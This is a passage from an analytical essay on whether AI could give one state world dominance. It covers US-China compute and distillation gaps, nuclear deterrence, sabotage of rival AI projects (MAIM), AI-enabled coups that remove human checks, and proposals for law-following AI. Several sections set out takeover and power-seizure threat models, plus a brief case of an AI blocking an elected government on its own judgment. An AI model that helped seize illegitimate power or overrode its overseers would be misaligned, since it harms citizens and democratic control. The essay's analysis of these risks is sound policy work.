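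American AI companies also earn far more than Chinese ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Current events therefore support the reinvestment of income in hardware more than any other part of Sytsma's model, though in his simulations reinvestment alone rarely produced a hundredfold gap.

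American companies and the American government are now trying to block diffusion, as Davidson said a leader would have to. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning from customers and look for signs of distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests it has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says the success rate of testers trying to recover hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 percent to less than 1 percent. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences. Hiding the reasoning also does less to protect coding ability, because customers can still see what the model does and check whether the code works.

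Chip restrictions may be having an effect too. Tom's Hardware says that the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips in other Asian countries, and that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that chips limit China most. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the extra power into useful computing without advanced chips and memory. If she is right, controlling the chip supply would slow China more than guarding ideas would. Chip controls might not work for long, since DeepSeek is already moving its software to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei.

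Even a nine-month lead in AI is far from economic dominance. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and Davidson thinks it would need about half.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A seven-month lead would matter much more if AI made AI research several times faster. Anthropic reports that AI now does 26 percent of the company's research work with little supervision. That is a large change in how one company works, but it doesn't show how much AI has sped up the research.

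Progress in the models themselves has been steadier. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without reasoning training have improved by only 6 points a year. Progress therefore sped up in 2024 because of a new training method, but it hasn't kept accelerating since.

If the pace had doubled for six months, the index would have risen by 14 points in that time instead of 7. The margins of error for individual models are mostly around two or three points either way, so a change that large should have been visible, though a smaller or very recent one might not be. The index covers models that outsiders can test, so it could miss gains that companies are still using only internally. Research may also be getting harder while automation keeps the index rising at a steady pace,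 in which case AI would be making a real contribution without causing an explosion.

A widening gap between the United States and China would not prove that AI had begun to accelerate its own development. Self-reinforcing technology widens the gap in Sytsma's model, but new limits on chips and distillation could also widen it by slowing China down. Faster progress at the American frontier without a matching increase in computing power would be much better evidence.

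## Whether nuclear weapons and rivals would prevent dominance

A country that outgrew the rest of the world would still have rivals able to destroy its cities. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and one of them might attack the leading country or sabotage its AI before that country got so far ahead.

### What a small arsenal protects

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment notes in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. A century ago, a country as small and poor as North Korea could hardly have resisted a determined great power without a strong ally.

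Nuclear weapons changed this because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The political scientist James Fearon explains the consequences in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. For example, Kim Jong Un would probably accept more risk to stay in power than any American president would to remove him.

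Nuclear weapons best protect a country's territory and the survival of its government. Nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a tariff, so a leading state could still set many of the rules for trade and technology. It could also put pressure on the 184 members of the United Nations that have no nuclear weapons, though some of them have allies that do. For decades the Soviet Union could have destroyed the United States, which still led much of the world. Nuclear weapons are therefore a much better defence against a decisive strategic advantage than against hegemony.

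### How certain an attacker would have to be

A nuclear arsenal deters an attack only if enough of it would survive to strike back. If an attack destroyed 95 percent of a country's 300 warheads, the 15 that survived could still destroy 15 cities. According to Winter-Levy, the dominant view among academic specialists is that even a strike that destroyed 90 percent of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons would be no real victory, because the remaining weapons would devastate the United States.

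The attack would have to be almost perfect. If the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of the 300 warheads, its chance of destroying them all would be only about 5 percent. A 90 percent chance of destroying them all would require a failure rate of no more than about one warhead in 2,850. Real failures would be correlated, because a single submarine can carry many warheads and one mistaken assumption could make the whole attack fail. But the attacker couldn't measure its chances in advance, because it couldn't rehearse the attack on the real arsenal.

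Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that AI is unlikely to provide this certainty. They accept that it could help a state find hidden weapons, interfere with an enemy's communications and intercept missiles. But the other side would respond by hiding its forces better, building decoys or moving its weapons more often. Many of these measures are cheap and don't require advanced AI. Lalwani also doubts that a president would risk the country's survival by trusting an AI system to have located every Chinese weapon.

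Their argument has some historical support. The US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War, but never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union. Intercepting the missiles that survive a first strike would also be hard. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a missile defence system that could cost around 3.5 trillion dollars over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

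American policy has long been based on a different view of partial success, called damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is much less bad than losing twenty. That is true, and it could matter to a leader who believed nuclear war was about to start anyway. It is a much weaker reason to attack in peacetime, because a country that didn't attack would be hit by no warheads instead of 15.

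### Whether a large gap in AI would change this

Deterrence has lasted partly because preserving an arsenal costs less than neutralising one. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could reverse this. Suppose a country without good AI pays $1 million for each new missile. If stopping a missile costs its rival $10 million, the country can afford to stay ahead by building more. If AI cut the rival's cost to $100,000, the country could no longer protect itself this way.

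Costs fall a hundredfold in this example, but Pimpale predicts only about a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would make the two costs equal. Even a tenfold fall looks optimistic on his evidence. Research and administration make up between half and two-thirds of spending at the two space-launch companies he examines, so if AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require large savings on manufacturing and parts. Pimpale partly addresses this by arguing that the price of specialised parts mostly reflects their design and testing, so they should get cheaper too.

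Whether a rival could adapt also depends on how much time it has. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI is speeding up research on detecting submarines tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made progress that would otherwise have taken a century, while navies plan their submarines to last for decades. Large new defence systems would be visible, so rivals would have some warning. But Winter-Levy points out that a state might use AI to learn much more from intelligence it already collects, and other countries might not notice.

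Winter-Levy and Lalwani treat a very sudden leap in AI as the main exception to their argument. Even then, they expect armed forces to take much longer to adopt a new technology than laboratories take to invent it. Fearon is more confident and thinks his argument applies even to superintelligence. He concedes that an AI able to control the minds of a country's leaders could defeat that country's deterrent, but considers this fanciful.

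Nuclear deterrence would probably survive a gradual lead in AI. It is least reliable against a sudden and very large lead, which is also the kind most likely to produce a hegemon. A lead of a given size would threaten countries with small arsenals more than those with large ones. By the usual estimates, China had about 600 warheads in 2025 and the United States about 3,700, so China has more reason to fear an American lead than the United States has to fear a Chinese one.

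### Why a declining state might fight now

War destroys lives and resources, so two states should usually be able to reach a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist Robert Powell explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) why they may fail to reach one when power is shifting quickly. The rising state may sincerely promise to be moderate later, but once it is stronger, it will be able to demand more. The declining state knows this, so it may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

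Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 in each of the next two decades. If they fight now, the winner keeps it for both decades, and each side suffers losses worth 20. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning, so war now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to it. If it waits, its chance of winning in the second decade falls to 10 percent. Fighting then would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10, so the rising state could offer it nothing without provoking a war. Even if the rising state gave it everything in the first decade, waiting would bring it only 100, so it does better by fighting now.

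If the declining state's chance of winning a war fell only to 50 percent, it could expect 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 from fighting in the second decade, so the rising state would have to offer it at least 30. A generous settlement in the first decade could then bring the declining state's total to 130, which is better than war. A slow change in power is safer because it allows this kind of bargain.

Nuclear weapons also help keep the peace in this model. If each side lost 100 in a war instead of 20, fighting now would be worth only 40, and the rising state could easily offer more than that. The Soviet Union did not start a great-power war to stop its rapid decline in the late 1980s, probably in part because it was confident that nobody would invade a nuclear power.

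With AI, a rival would also be unsure whether the shift in power would happen at all. Suppose China's leaders put the probability that AI can give any state dominance at 0.3. If it can, they think there is a 0.5 chance that the United States will attain it, and then a 0.4 chance that it will use its dominance to destroy their state. The probability of the outcome they fear is

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06.

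Whether war looks worthwhile depends on how bad that outcome would be and how much harm war would do. If they valued the loss at 1,000, the expected loss from waiting would be 60. An attack that was certain to work would look worthwhile if the harm from war were 40, but not if it were 100. An attack with only a 50 percent chance of working would prevent an expected loss of just 30, so it would not look worthwhile even if the harm were 40.

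The main danger of an attack would be nuclear war. If China's leaders thought nuclear war would be as bad as destruction by the United States, an attack that was certain to stop the project would make sense to them only if it carried less than a 6 percent risk of nuclear war. All these figures are invented, but a small change in beliefs could matter a great deal. Clear signs of an intelligence explosion might raise the first probability from 0.3 to 0.9, which would raise the acceptable risk of nuclear war from 6 to 18 percent. Successful reassurance would lower the last probability instead.

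### Threatening the project itself

A rival could threaten to disable an AI project instead of going to war over it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals, because it might either lose control of an AI that could endanger everyone or keep control and dominate them. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and moving to open attacks only if that failed. A government that expected this would have little reason to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the AI powers, because the largest computing facilities are hard to hide and very expensive to protect.

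In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reject a national project to build superintelligence first and then dictate terms, as Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes, arguing that China would not wait for the United States to finish. They expect the threat of sabotage to produce a standoff that slows the most dangerous work and gives governments time to agree on inspections. If China were leading, the United States could use the same threat to restrain it.

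Critics first ask how a rival would know when to act. Progress in AI happens inside computers, so it is harder to detect than a nuclear test. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so they could follow an American project closely and still fail to see what it would make possible. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on most AI companies is easy, and that the threat of sabotage would give rivals the leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a facility and report whether it complied without revealing its secrets.

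There is also no obvious point at which a project becomes intolerable, so a leader could add computing power gradually and never give its rivals a clear occasion to act. Delaney collects replies to this objection, drawing partly on a later defence of the proposal by Hendrycks and a colleague. One is that uncertainty can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is more cautious than it would be if NATO never responded. Another is that a rival could start with minor sabotage, which would show the leader what the rival won't tolerate.

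The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to reduce this risk by building data centres far from cities and by making sure each side knows in advance which steps the other might take. The second measure fits badly with the argument that uncertainty deters, because a government that makes its limits clear also shows its rival how far it can safely go. The safest kinds of sabotage are also the least likely to stop a well-funded project, so a rival determined to stop one might have to do something much more provocative.

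Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will delay the project by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if it does so, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that China interferes and the United States backs down. They also imply about a 17 percent chance of a confrontation in which neither side gives way, for a total 42 percent chance of serious Chinese interference.

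Critics of the proposal would rather make an attack unnecessary or futile. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, whoever wins the race. Hendrycks and colleagues think hardening the largest data centres would be destabilising, because rivals might see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Protection discourages a rival that mainly doubts an attack would work, but it may convince one that mainly fears the project's purpose to act soon.

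### How likely a preventive attack is

RAND researchers are less worried about war than Hendrycks and colleagues. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This weakens the hope that rivals would prevent dominance, because the state most tempted to attack might be the future hegemon.

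The history of nuclear weapons fits that finding fairly well. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons and Israel did. States have attacked weaker countries to stop them from getting a powerful weapon, but they have been much more careful with countries that could hit back hard. If China had a secure arsenal, the United States would risk nuclear retaliation by attacking it, and China would run the same risk by attacking an American AI project.

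Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack. Delaney includes computer sabotage, which states already carry out against each other, while Burdette and Demelash ask about war. Someone could accept Delaney's high estimate of interference and still think war is unlikely.

Forecasters disagree more about how fast AI will progress. Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI's benefits arrive gradually, a country that is behind has little reason to attack, because it would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If a small lead suddenly becomes decisive, that country may see waiting as worse than war. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in the RAND and Perry World House collection that AI may be able to do most valuable computer work by 2027. He warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. Karl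 Mueller of RAND, in another chapter, doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks countries would need more than a few years after that to adopt it widely. He adds that China might prefer to let American companies make the discoveries and then copy them, in which case an attack would only delay China's own progress.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, reaches the opposite conclusion about speed in the same collection. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when neither side knows how capable the other's systems are, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Her argument depends heavily on openness, but racing usually gives companies and governments more reason to keep secrets, and it would be hard to keep the peace through the surprise of a fast, secret race.

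Forecasters also disagree about what leaders will believe, which Mueller thinks matters more than what AI can really do. In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the revised version of the RAND paper to mean that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in very powerful AI. He sees a trap, since warning leaders might increase the danger but leaving them unprepared seems irresponsible. Uncertainty could also restrain leaders, who may avoid great risks when they can't tell how large or how close a danger is, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*.

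None of these forecasts rests on direct evidence, since no state has yet come close to dominance through AI. The case for a low probability of war seems stronger while the lead stays small and nuclear arsenals stay secure. It would be much weaker if, within a few months, the lead grew large and the arsenals became vulnerable.

### Why few states balanced against America after 1991

Balance-of-power theory predicts that other states will arm or ally against the strongest one, but they did little of either against the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russian military spending fell sharply, most European countries cut theirs, and several former Soviet allies joined NATO. When governments opposed American policy, they mostly used what the political scientist Robert Pape called soft balancing, such as refusing at the United Nations to support the invasion of Iraq.

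William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the American lead was too large for any likely coalition to match. Geography also helped the United States, because Russia, China, Japan and Germany all have powerful neighbours. If one of them armed, it would alarm those neighbours before it worried the United States across an ocean. Fearon's account of nuclear weapons suggests another reason the lead lasted. Russia and China were already safe from invasion, so they didn't need to match American tanks and aircraft.

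Other countries also had time to catch up with the United States. China's military spending rose every year for three decades, and its leaders could reasonably expect the gap to narrow. Other countries also had no chance to stop the United States from becoming dominant, because it became dominant when the Soviet Union collapsed. An AI hegemon, by contrast, would have to rise while its rivals could see what was happening and try to stop it.

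Most of these reasons would be weaker if one state were gaining a large lead in AI. Its rivals might no longer trust their nuclear weapons to protect them, and if the gap was growing, they couldn't count on catching up later. The leader should therefore expect more resistance while it was pulling ahead than the United States met after 1991. But once it was far enough ahead, Wohlforth's argument about the size of the gap would apply more strongly, and other states might stop trying to match it.

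China would probably meet more resistance than the United States. It borders Russia and India, and Japan and South Korea are nearby. All four have large armed forces, and Russia and India have nuclear weapons. The United States has two much weaker neighbours, and many of its potential opponents worry more about each other than about the United States.

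## Whether a constitution would still restrain the state at home

If foreign rivals could no longer stop a leading state, its own citizens and institutions would have to restrain it. South Koreans restrained theirs on the night of 3 December 2024, after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff barricaded the doors, crowds gathered outside, and many soldiers held back. The 190 members who got into the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave in within about six hours of declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

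### Who has to refuse

Yoon's decree broke the constitution, but the text couldn't stop him by itself. Constitutional limits work when the people a ruler depends on refuse to help him break them. Voters can remove him, soldiers can stay in their barracks, and taxpayers and their representatives can withhold money. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years, then had to recall it in 1640 because he couldn't pay for a war against the Scots. When officers seized Berlin in 1920, the coup collapsed within days because civil servants wouldn't work for them and workers across Germany went on strike. Judges can declare an order unlawful, but they need officials to carry out their rulings.

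Even rare refusals can restrain a ruler who needs many people to cooperate. Suppose an illegal plan needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. The plan would stay secret about once in 23,000 attempts. If it needed only ten people, it would stay secret about 90 percent of the time. People influence one another's decisions, so the real odds would be less extreme, but a ruler who needs fewer people would still run less risk that someone refuses.

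### What changes when AI does the work

Even a dictator has to persuade some soldiers and officials to obey. In a 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that if AI systems could replace those people, a very small group might take power even in an established democracy. The group could include an elected head of government or the head of an AI company.

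A government might escape constitutional limits without amending the constitution if AI replaced the soldiers and officials who can now resist its orders. An army of robots might obey whoever controlled it. Officials usually resist more quietly than soldiers, for instance by asking for an order in writing or enforcing a bad rule slowly. They can do this because they have discretion over individual cases, but Bullock, Hammond and Krier expect AI to take over much of that discretion (*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, 2025). Courts could still rule against the government, but a ruling would achieve little if the systems that carried out policy took instructions only from the executive.

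Taxpayers might lose influence too. The American federal government gets about five-sixths of its revenue from income and payroll taxes on individuals, so it needs most of them to work and pay. If AI did most of the work, a few companies could supply the money instead, and a general strike would no longer be much of a threat. Oil revenue is the nearest precedent, and political scientists disagree about whether it helps autocrats stay in power. Michael Ross has argued that it does, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no such effect when they followed countries over long periods. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one.

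People would still be able to vote, and automation probably weakens elections less directly than it weakens any other check on the state. But elections restrain a government only if it leaves office when it loses, and in the worst case nobody could force it to.

This would probably take time. Governments adopt new tools slowly. Bullock and colleagues describe a trial in which software correctly identified fraudulent firms, but the tax department had no settled process for acting on the results. Armies would also need robots that can do what soldiers do. A slow transition would give legislators time to write new rules, but a hegemon is most likely to emerge from sudden progress, which would leave them very little.

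The argument applies to China as well. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army jailed him and other commanders carried out the order. A leadership with automated forces wouldn't have needed any commander's cooperation.

### How weaker checks could affect other countries

A leader who depends on fewer people at home may also be a worse partner abroad. Hyde and Saunders (2025) argue this about the United States in *The Unconstrained Future of World Order*, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Their term "domestic audience constraint" means the limits that politically important people and institutions at home can place on a leader's policies. A country's institutions set the usual level of constraint, but leaders can loosen it for a while by acting in secret, or tighten it by making a public threat that would be embarrassing to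 drop.

Hyde and Saunders think three trends have weakened the constraint on American presidents. The media have fragmented, so a president can speak to his own supporters without having to persuade anyone else. Polarisation keeps those supporters loyal whatever he does. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave presidents broad powers that it has found hard to take back. They conclude that the United States now effectively has the foreign policy of a personalist regime, in which one person makes the decisions.

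The link to public goods comes from an older theory about what leaders need to stay in power. Suppose a leader has $10 billion to spend in a country of 100 million people. He can buy a public good worth $500 to every citizen, or divide the money among his supporters. If he needs 50 million supporters, dividing the money gives them only $200 each, so they would prefer the public good. If he needs only 1 million, he can give them $10,000 each. Supporters gain more from the divided money whenever he needs fewer than 20 million of them. Hyde and Saunders expect a president with a loyal base to invest less in public goods such as science, defence and future prosperity, which also support American leadership abroad.

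If AI replaced soldiers and officials, the number of supporters a leader needed could fall much further. But AI could also make the country so rich that he could reward his supporters lavishly and still fund vaccines for the world. Other countries would then depend on his generosity, because he would no longer have a political reason to provide public goods.

Weaker checks also make promises less reliable, since in Ikenberry's account those checks made democratic commitments believable. Hyde and Saunders add that a later president who wanted the country to lead again might lack the means, for example if the government had lost its scientists or its reputation for repaying debt.

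The evidence for all this is fairly weak. In what they call a thought experiment, Hyde and Saunders reverse earlier findings, such as that democracies keep their alliance commitments better, to predict what an unconstrained United States would do. They don't measure domestic constraint or estimate its effects. But a difference between democracies and dictatorships may not show what happens when one democracy loses some of its checks. In *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*, Hyde and Saunders (2020) had already noted that democratic and autocratic leaders often face similar levels of constraint. The 2025 article also had little room for a test, since it belongs to a journal issue that Leeds, Mosley and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Global Governance and World Order*, introduce as fifteen short essays. American withdrawals from international bodies since 2025 fit the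 prediction, but many of them happened before the article appeared, so they don't test it either.

### What V-Dem found

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, tries to measure domestic checks. Typically five or more experts answer each question about a country, and the project combines their answers into a liberal democracy index that runs from 0 to 1. The United States' score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, its largest one-year drop in data going back to 1789. V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the 2025 score, so random error is unlikely to explain the whole fall. The measured fall could still be too large if the experts' answers reflected a shared dislike of the president.

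V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies the United States as an electoral democracy but no longer a liberal one, for the first time in over fifty years. Its measure of legislative constraints on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while its measure of judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. In 2025, Congress passed 49 laws and President Trump signed 225 executive orders. He also dismissed the inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside government, at 17 or more agencies. None of this required AI or a constitutional amendment. Elections still score well, but their 2025 scores reflect the 2024 vote because V-Dem scores elections only in the years when they happen.

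Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators say in a commentary printed with the report that it overstates some conclusions, particularly about the global decline. They don't dispute the American result, which they call "the big story". They point out that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change on the same index between 2024 and 2025.

Their criticism matters more for the other possible members of a democratic coalition. The report newly lists the United Kingdom and Italy as "autocratizing", meaning that their democracies are declining. This label depends on when the report dates the start of each decline, and the four investigators consider those dates arbitrary in many respects. Australia, Japan and New Zealand remain liberal democracies, and South Korea improved significantly. China scores 0.04 on the index. The United States, which had the largest recent fall on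 the index, would hold a majority of the votes under MacAskill's plan.

### Where even a healthy constitution stops

V-Dem's index measures how a state treats its own people, so a country could score perfectly while giving foreigners no protection. The American Constitution gives them very little outside American territory. For example, a federal law required groups that received American funding for work against HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. American charities won an exemption in 2013 on free-speech grounds. In 2020 the Supreme Court refused to extend the exemption to their foreign affiliates, because foreign organisations abroad have no rights under the Constitution.

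Domestic checks are also weakest in foreign affairs, where courts and legislatures usually defer to the executive. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to stop after 60 days, or 90 at most, unless Congress approves. If a president carries on anyway, Congress has to pass a measure to stop him, which he can veto, so he needs the support of only a little over a third of one house. In 2019 both houses voted to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen. Trump vetoed the measure, and the Senate's 53 to 45 vote to override him fell well short of two-thirds. Courts rarely step in to enforce the limits. When members of Congress sued over the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, an appeals court ruled that they had no standing.

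AI could weaken these limits further. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya beyond the 60-day limit, arguing that the operation didn't count as "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little danger. The Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025 about its attacks on boats it accused of carrying drugs. If machines did all the fighting, a president could say the same about almost any war. Congress could still refuse to pay, as it did in 1973 to end American bombing in Cambodia, but that threat would matter less if AI made wars cheap.

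### A company or the government

A constitution restrains the controller of the AI only if that controller is the government. The American Constitution mostly limits public authorities, so a company that became dominant would have far fewer constitutional obligations to citizens than a president does.

MacAskill and Hadshar expect the government to take control, with good reason. It has the army, the police and the courts, and a company can't easily hide or move a large data centre. The Defense Production Act already lets a president make companies put defence orders first.

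A dispute in February 2026 showed how much pressure a government can put on a company without seizing anything. It also showed that a company acting as a check on the government can need a court to protect it. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wouldn't drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked these measures.

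The government might also fail to take control, because it depends on the companies' engineers and its officials may not understand how powerful a system is until the company has already used it. Bullock and colleagues warn that private groups with AGI could leave the state too weak to govern. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) compares AI companies to the East India Company, which collected taxes, raised armies and ran courts for millions of people. The British Crown did not take over until 1858, almost a century after the company gained the right to tax Bengal. The company had also depended on a British charter and the protection of the British navy, whereas an AI company with a decisive advantage might not need a state's permission or protection.

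Joint control currently seems the most likely outcome. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model to only about 50 vetted partners. Stanger thinks this may have been responsible, but that no private firm should make such a choice alone. An executive order of 2 June then set up a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. According to Stanger, the testing process is classified, and the government showed the detailed framework to a handful of companies but will not publish it. Citizens are protected when a company and a government can each say no to the other, and they would lose that protection if the two became partners and kept the terms secret.

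### Proposed remedies

If AI replaces people who might have refused illegal orders, developers could build the AI to refuse them. Legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI agents should follow the law and refuse orders to break it, especially when they work for a government. Such agents could refuse more reliably than people, since soldiers have often obeyed orders they knew were criminal.

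Someone would still have to decide what the law requires. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers told the CIA that it could legally waterboard prisoners. An AI that accepted such opinions would restrain the government very little, while one that trusted its own judgment could block an elected government. If that judgment was wrong, every copy would make the same mistake at once. An AI might do better to refuse only flagrant violations and follow the courts when they disagree with the executive, although a court can take months to rule. It would protect foreigners only as far as American law does, unless its rules also covered other countries' sovereignty.

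Governments and companies could also publish the rules their AI systems follow, so that outsiders could notice when an instruction favoured one person or party. In January 2026, Anthropic published a statement of principles for its Claude models, which includes an instruction not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the company can rewrite the statement, which doesn't cover some of its specialised models.

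Official rules tend to leave out the riskiest uses. A White House memorandum of April 2025 tells federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses and to have people oversee the most consequential ones. It exempts national security systems, and a president can withdraw it at any time. The European Union has banned some uses of AI, such as social scoring, since February 2025, but its AI Act doesn't apply to military or national security purposes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but it doesn't regulate whose orders a government's AI should obey.

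Sharing oversight among the branches of government would address part of this. Congress and the courts could employ their own inspectors, with access to the instructions the executive gives its AI and to records of what the AI did. The inspectors shouldn't depend on the people they inspect. Stanger illustrates the problem with Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company created and funded. Mark Zuckerberg didn't consult the board before he rewrote the platform's rules on speech in January 2025. Inspectors who answered to Congress would be more independent of the executive, but judging by V-Dem's figures, a Congress controlled by the president's party may not use its powers.

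Legislators, judges and opposition parties would also be in a stronger position if they had AI as capable as the executive's. Stanger would go further and have public libraries and other local institutions run their own systems. She estimates that a starting network of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years. Small local systems could help people check what a government tells them, but they couldn't match an executive with vastly more computing power. Access also needs limits, because some systems could help people make biological weapons. Stanger would require users to prove their identity before using the most dangerous capabilities.

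For a state that wanted to lead the world, wide access would also be a security risk. More copies of the best systems would give rivals more chances to steal them, which might shrink the state's lead. Giving access only to Congress, the courts and the fifty state governments would be less risky than a public release, but each would need enough computing power, and staff willing to use it against the executive.

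## Whether a dominant state could bind itself toward others

In Ikenberry's account of post-war settlements, a leading state accepts limits on its power because it expects to decline and needs other countries' cooperation. A state that AI had made permanently dominant and self-sufficient would have neither reason. This is an inference from his theory, since no such state has existed. A dominant government might still keep its promises because it thought breaking them was wrong, but other countries couldn't count on that.

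In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest ask how the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" its rivals, meaning to use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival as states. Their main concern is American security, because a rival that expected to be trampled might attack first. The United States could keep this promise and still dictate the terms of trade to everyone, so even a fully credible promise would fall well short of the benevolent leadership that supporters of hegemony hope for.

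### Why today's promise might not last

A government often keeps its word because other states can punish it, for instance by refusing its next treaty. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what it would do once nobody could punish it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. The problem also applies to the threat of losing money. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year, so a loss of $1 trillion would be about 3 percent of a year's output. If AI made its economy a hundred times larger, the same loss would be about 0.03 percent.

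Intentions can change as well as power. Theorists call a state's hidden intentions its "type" and usually assume that the type stays fixed. In reality voters may choose a more aggressive president, or a president may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In their model, a rival that trusts the present government will still hold back from attacking only if

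chance that the leader turns aggressive ≤ cost of war / cost of being trampled.

If the rival would lose 20 units from war and 100 from being trampled, it would prefer peace as long as the chance of being trampled stayed below 20 percent. If each American presidential election had a 10 percent chance of producing an aggressive winner, the chance of at least one would reach 27 percent by the third election. The rival might then attack even if it believed the current government's promise, because it didn't trust that government's successors. A Chinese promise would have the same weakness. A dictator may stay in office longer than a president, but outsiders know even less about who will replace him.

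### Four ways to make a promise expensive

Anyone can make a promise that requires no sacrifice, so states sometimes accept a loss to make their promises believable. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification of these losses, which is based on when the state incurs them and whether its later conduct changes their size.

| Signal | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise reduce the cost? | Example |
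|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, to nothing | A public vow that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Scrapping a fleet of bombers |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Paying to maintain a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the state gets its money back | A deposit held by a third party |

A public vow works if breaking it would damage the state's reputation by more than the state would gain. Patell and Guest doubt that it would. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the country benefited, and a Chinese leader would have even less to fear from the public. Foreign governments usually punish a state that breaks its word by refusing to cooperate next time, but a state with a decisive advantage might "outgrow the international system entirely". The state would still lose something by breaking its vow, since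 most countries would rather be admired than rule as tyrants, but Patell and Guest think this loss is probably too small to make the vow believable by itself.

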